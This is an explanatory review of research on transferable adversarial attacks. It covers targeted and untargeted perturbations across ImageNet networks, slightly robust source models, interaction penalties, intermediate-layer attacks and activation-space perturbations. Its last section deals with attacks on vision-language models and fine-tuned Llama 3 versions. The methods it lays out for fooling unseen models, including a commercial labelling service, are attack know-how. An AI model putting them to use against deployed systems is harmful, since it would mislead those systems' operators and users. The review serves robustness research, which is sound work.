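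In 2016, Liu and colleagues ran untargeted and targeted attacks on their five ImageNet networks. For the targeted attacks, they gave each of the 100 images a target label far in meaning from the true one. When they used a single network to search for the perturbation, that network always assigned the target label to the perturbed image, but the other networks almost never did.

| Networks used to make the perturbation | Untargeted: a new network makes any mistake | Targeted: a new network predicts the chosen label |
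|---|---|---|
| One | 61–95% (size about 23) | 0–4% (size about 23) |
| Four together | 94–100% (size about 17) | 11–46% (size about 30) |

Size is the root mean square change in pixel values, as before. Making the single-source perturbations larger didn't help the target labels transfer.

An untargeted perturbation works on the new network if any of the 999 wrong logits exceeds the correct one, but a targeted perturbation works only if the chosen logit exceeds all 999 others. Liu and colleagues mapped the networks' predictions on a plane of images. The boundaries of the correct label nearly coincided, but far from the original photograph the networks, even the three ResNets, predicted different labels. Each network predicted at most 21 of the 1,000 labels across its whole map, which helps explain why a single gradient step usually failed to produce the chosen label even on the source network.

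Using four source networks adds constraints that help a perturbation transfer, because they rule out perturbations that depend on the peculiarities of one network. The search maximised the average probability that the four networks gave to the target label. The fifth network then predicted that label for 38–46% of images if it was a ResNet, 24% if it was VGG-16 and 11% if it was GoogLeNet. Much of the higher rate for ResNets is probably because two of the four sources were also ResNets in those tests. The larger perturbations may also have contributed to the improvement over a single source.

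The results also held on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data the researchers didn't know. The researchers themselves judged that it returned a label close to the target for 18% of the images made with four networks and 2% of those made with VGG-16 alone.

### Slightly robust source models

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, varied the source network's training by using versions of ResNet-50 that other researchers had adversarially trained with different ℓ2 budgets. They gave each of 1,000 ImageNet images a random target class and ran 300 attack steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. These are the targeted success rates when the attack maximised the target class's logit.

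| Target network | Ordinary source | Source trained with ℓ2 budget 0.1 | Source trained with ℓ2 budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

With pixel values between 0 and 1, a training budget of 0.1 is small, since the attack's perturbations could be about 240 times as long. Yet this small amount of robustness quadrupled the success rate on ResNet-50 v2 and raised it more than eightfold on ViT.

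The rates in the first column also depend heavily on the attack. When Springer and colleagues used the ordinary source model but minimised the cross-entropy instead of maximising the target logit, success on VGG16 fell from 40.0% to 9.6%. In 2016, only 1% of target labels had transferred from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, even with larger perturbations. Those earlier perturbations therefore failed to transfer partly because of the method used to find them.

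Springer and colleagues propose that a slightly robust network relies on features that overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested, while two ordinary networks may share few features with each other. A very robust network doesn't use many of the fragile features that ordinary networks use, so attacks made on it leave those features unchanged. This explains why attack success on the convolutional networks peaked when the source network's training budget was about 0.1 and fell at larger budgets. It also fits the finding that attacks on adversarially trained targets succeeded more often as the source became more robust.

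Alternatively, light adversarial training may make the source's loss smoother, so the attack is less likely to follow details found only in that network. This would agree with Demontis and colleagues, who found that attacks transfer better from models whose loss varies little between training sets. Adversarial training changes both the features and the smoothness of the loss, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. It also used only one source architecture.

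### Targeted rates in recent work

Recent papers use different targets and scoring rules, so their figures don't form a single trend. The choice of source model still makes a large difference. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports that when one standard attack used VGG16 as the source, it made Inception v3 predict the chosen label for only 0.6% of images. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the source, the same attack succeeded on 26.8% of images against Inception v3 and 82.3% against DenseNet-121.

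*Everywhere Attack* (2025) proposes optimising the perturbation towards the target class in separate parts of the image as well as in the whole image. In one set of tests with a ResNet-50 source, this raised the average success rate on other networks from 25.8% to 36.1%. The extra objectives again apply to the source model, where they seem to favour perturbations that don't depend on one small detail.

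Transformers are still harder to attack with perturbations made on convolutional networks. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that leading targeted methods still did very poorly on two transformers, ViT and Swin, when the source was a ResNet-50. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (September 2026) reports average success rates of 21–30% from a ResNet-50 to five other networks, including a Swin. But it counts an attack as successful if the target class is among the network's top five predictions, and its method generates new images instead of adding small perturbations, so these rates aren't comparable with the others.

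Untargeted attacks have improved too. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared many of them under the same conditions, with a ResNet-50 source and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. GRA, one of the stronger methods, made VGG-16 misclassify 84.6% of images, Swin 70.9% and ViT 46.3%. The gap between how often untargeted and targeted attacks transfer is therefore much narrower than in 2016, but it hasn't closed.

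### Ten features at once

Even an attack that aims for a chosen label has to control only one prediction. An attack that had to change ten separate features on the target model might transfer less often. For example, if each change transferred with probability 0.8, independently of the others, all ten would transfer in 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of cases.

Independence is a strong assumption. With it, ten changes that each transfer with probability 0.8 all transfer in about 11% of cases. Suppose instead that every change transfers on half the images, and on the other half each transfers independently with probability 0.6. The average for each change is still 0.8, but all ten transfer in about 50% of cases. If the ten always succeed or fail together, the figure is 80%. Shared geometry should raise the figure, because two networks that arrange their features alike should respond similarly to the whole perturbation.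 Conflicts between changes can lower it. If exactly two of the ten failed every time, but not always the same two, each could still transfer in 80% of cases, but all ten would never transfer together.

The closest direct measurement comes from a second experiment by Springer and colleagues. They tried to perturb an image so that it produced the same activations as a different target image in the last layer before the source network's output. In a ResNet-50, this layer has 2,048 units, so the perturbation has to bring 2,048 features close to chosen values at once. They paired each of 990 starting images with each of ten targets, which gave 9,900 perturbed images for each source network. They then ran each perturbed image and its target through other networks and measured the cosine similarity between the two activation vectors.

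The features transferred poorly from the ordinary source, with an average cosine of 0.33 on VGG16 and 0.07 on ViT. The average rose to 0.53 and 0.20 from the source trained with a budget of 0.1, then fell back to 0.33 and 0.09 from one trained with a budget of 5. Yet the ordinary source's targeted attacks produced the chosen label on VGG16 for 40% of images. Springer and colleagues conclude that a label can transfer through a few highly vulnerable features, even if most other features don't change as intended.

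These cosines need a baseline, which the published table doesn't include. Two unrelated images can have fairly similar activation vectors, especially in layers whose activations are never negative. For CLIP, the average cosine from the ordinary source was 0.53, even though the chosen label hardly ever transferred. Comparing different sources on the same target network is therefore safer than comparing different targets. An average cosine also doesn't show how often a given set of features all changed together, so it doesn't give us a measured value to replace the 11% in the toy calculation.

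### Perturbations whose parts depend on each other

The ten changes could also be parts of one perturbation, such as changes to ten patches of an image. In another toy calculation, each part works on a new network with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The attack then succeeds 11% of the time if it needs all ten parts, and 88% of the time if any seven are enough. A perturbation should therefore transfer better if its parts do harm separately than if they work only in combination.

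Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, measured this dependence with a tool from game theory. They define v(S) as the highest wrong logit minus the correct logit when the image includes only the pixel changes in a set S. The attack succeeds when v is positive. If the pixel changes are added one at a time in a random order, the Shapley value of a change is the average amount by which adding it raises v.

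The interaction between changes i and j compares their joint contribution with their separate ones:

Iᵢⱼ = φ(i and j as one unit) − φ(i, with j always absent) − φ(j, with i always absent)

where φ is the Shapley value. A positive interaction means that the two changes do more harm together than separately, and a negative one means that they get in each other's way. If there are only two changes, the definition reduces to

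I₁₂ = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

The four-pixel classifier is linear, so each pixel change lowers the margin by 0.4 or 0.6 regardless of the others, and every interaction is zero. For the product feature x₁·x₂, changing both inputs from 1 to −1 gives an interaction of −1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −4. If v is quadratic, the interaction is exactly the second-derivative term from the earlier discussion of product features.

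Calculating every pairwise interaction would take far too long for an image, but the average over all pairs has a much simpler form:

average I = (1/(n − 1)) × average over i of [v(all) − v(all except i) − v(i only) + v(none)]

where n is the number of changes. Wang, Ren and colleagues proved that a perturbation built up over many gradient steps tends to have a larger average interaction than one made in a single step. Here is a sketch of the reason for a smooth loss with gradient g and second-derivative matrix H.

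1. One large step along the gradient gives the perturbation αm·g, where α is the size of a small step and m is the number of small steps it replaces.
2. If the attack takes the m small steps separately, the gradient changes along the way. To first order in H, the perturbation becomes αm·g + ½α²m(m − 1)·Hg.
3. Leaving out the diagonal of H, the total interaction is proportional to δᵀHδ. The extra term raises δᵀHδ by about α³m²(m − 1)‖Hg‖², which can't be negative.

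An attack that takes many small steps adapts the perturbation to the curvature of the source model's loss. Another network's loss may curve differently, so the perturbation may transfer poorly. In the 2026 benchmark, a ten-step attack fooled its source, ResNet-50, on 99.6% of images but VGG-16 on only 36.5%. A one-step attack fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% and VGG-16 on 54.6%. But the one-step attack changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, while the ten steps can partly cancel, so some of this difference may come from the size of the perturbations.

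Wang, Ren and colleagues controlled for size by stopping each attack when its perturbation reached the same ℓ2 length. They varied the attack's settings, made perturbations on two ResNets and two DenseNets, and transferred them from one family to the other. Perturbations made with settings that produced larger interactions on the source model did less harm to the target model. Each data point is an average over all the test images for one setting, so the correlation does little to explain why one image's perturbation transfers and another's doesn't.

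As a more direct test, they penalised the average interaction during the attack, treating each cell of a 16 × 16 grid as one unit. With an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, the success rate of untargeted attacks transferred from DenseNet-201 to Inception v4 rose from 37.6% to 63.0%. Success rates for attacks from ResNet-34 on three networks trained to resist transferred attacks rose from 5–11% to 15–30%. Their proofs suggest that some older methods for improving transfer, such as adding momentum to the steps or averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image, also reduce interactions.

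However, besides removing cooperation between cells, the penalty probably also makes each cell more harmful by itself. The term v(i only) has a minus sign in the formula, so raising it lowers the average interaction. This would explain why, in the paper, perturbations made using only the interaction penalty, with no term for causing a wrong prediction, still fooled other networks at a moderate rate. The experiment is good evidence that perturbations with separately harmful parts transfer well, but weaker evidence that interactions themselves prevent transfer. A 2022 follow-up, *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, used the same measure, the Shapley interaction index from game theory, to analyze more attacks.

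### Aiming at an inner layer

In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) improved transfer by targeting inner features, although Springer and colleagues' feature-matching experiment might suggest that attacks should avoid them altogether. The intermediate level attack starts with an adversarial example x′ from an ordinary attack and modifies it as follows.

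1. Choose a layer of the source network and record how x′ changes its activations, Δ′ = F(x′) − F(x), where F(x) is the layer's output.
2. Search within the same pixel budget for a new image x″ that maximises the dot product of its own change, Δ″ = F(x″) − F(x), with Δ′.

The pixel budget limits the change to the image, but the change in a layer's activations can keep growing. The new image therefore moves the layer's activations further in roughly the direction the first attack found. The next table gives the accuracy of three networks on CIFAR-10 images perturbed using a ResNet18, so lower accuracy means better transfer.

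| Target network | Momentum attack | With the layer step | Carlini–Wagner attack | With the layer step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet18 | 33.8% | 30.6% | 85.4% | 41.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 35.1% | 30.4% | 84.4% | 41.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 45.1% | 37.7% | 90.6% | 57.3% |

The gain was much larger for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which had transferred poorly before. With the momentum attack, the layer step made the perturbation slightly less effective against the source model, whose accuracy rose from 5.7% to 11.3%.

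This attack involves many features, but it only has to raise a single number, the dot product, and many combinations of features can do that. The matching experiment instead required all 2,048 features to approach chosen values. The two results are compatible because a perturbation that pushes a layer hard in a generally harmful direction can transfer well even if one that reproduces an exact pattern of activations doesn't.

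Transfer depends on the choice of layer. Huang and colleagues estimated the best direction for transfer by attacking several networks together. The ordinary attack's direction was closer to this estimate in later layers, which favours using them, but transfer worsened in the last few. They attribute this to the source network's boundary being too close to linear there to resemble the boundaries of other networks. The layer step can also help targeted attacks. In "Two Heads Are Better Than One", it raised the rate at which chosen labels transferred from VGG16 to ResNet-50 from 7.5% to 12.7%.

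### Adding the perturbation to the activations

Huang and colleagues used an inner layer to choose the perturbation but added it to the image. An attacker with access to a network's internals could add a vector directly to its activations. Randomly rotating the activations doesn't change the effect of input perturbations, but it greatly weakens most activation perturbations. Gupta and colleagues calculated how much of the harm should remain after the rotation.

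1. Let the network's score be w·h, where the activation vector h has H dimensions. The activation perturbation of length ε that raises the score most is δ = εw/‖w‖, which raises it by ε‖w‖.
2. Make a second network by replacing h with Q⁻¹h and w with Qᵀw, where Q is a random rotation or reflection. The two networks give the same output for every input.
3. Adding δ to the second network's activations changes its score by (Qᵀw)·δ = w·Qδ = ε(w·Qw)/‖w‖.
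4. Dividing by the effect on the first network gives the transfer ratio, R = (w·Qw)/‖w‖². This is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw.
5. Because Q is random, Qw is equally likely to point in any direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector. It averages zero. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1, so R² averages 1/H.
6. For large H, R is close to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√H. Its average absolute value is therefore about √(2/(πH)).

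For H = 512, the width of ResNet18's last hidden layer, this is 0.035, so the perturbation typically has 3.5% of its original effect, and half the time it moves the score in the wrong direction. A stronger attack can make up for some of the loss, because it needs only a fraction of its original effect to succeed. But even an attack with ten times the necessary strength succeeds only if R is at least 0.1, which happens about 1% of the time.

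Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that separately trained networks differ by more than a rotation, so they also tested the prediction on ten ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. They took 20 images of one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make a network assign all of them to another chosen class. They made perturbations using one, three, five or seven of the networks and tested them on the rest. Image perturbations worked about as well on the new networks as on those used to make them, or slightly worse. Activation perturbations were much less successful on new networks, although those added at the first layer sometimes transferred a little.

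Attacking more source models made no apparent difference to transfer. This seems to conflict with the results of Liu and colleagues, and with those of Wang, Ren and colleagues, whose standard attack fooled Inception v3 on 26–36% of images when it used one source model and 68% when it used three together. The earlier formula for combining source gradients suggests why activation attacks might behave differently. If the activation gradients of any two networks have a cosine of zero, the combined gradient also has a cosine of zero with the target's, so adding sources can't help. The image attacks already transferred almost as well as they worked on their sources, so adding sources could improve transfer only slightly.

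Activation perturbations did transfer between models with aligned activations. Gupta and colleagues compared 13 versions of one Llama 3 language model, the original and 12 saved while fine-tuning it on three datasets. For the same input text, the activations of any two versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Activation attacks consistently transferred between versions but mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models.

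Some pairs of independently developed models scored as high as 0.99 on centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that ignores rotations, which is close to the scores of the fine-tuned versions. High CKA is therefore not enough to predict that an activation attack will transfer, because the directions themselves must also match.

Gupta and colleagues use the same idea to explain why two 2024 studies couldn't transfer image attacks between vision-language models. Many of these models convert an image into vectors for the language model using an adapter, which each model learns separately. Gupta and colleagues argue that an image therefore acts more like an activation perturbation than an input perturbation. As evidence, they found that activations just after the adapter were dissimilar in every pair of models they compared. They also found that perturbations did transfer when they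 were added at that point and optimised only for the language model.

I think whether image attacks transfer depends more on how similarly the models respond to images than on whether an image counts as an input. The proof that input perturbations transfer applies to networks that compute the same function, and two models with different adapters don't respond to images the same way. Other studies have transferred image attacks between vision-language models, often with an easier goal, such as changing the response to one request instead of every request. Gupta and colleagues could not determine whether the difference in goals explains the different results.
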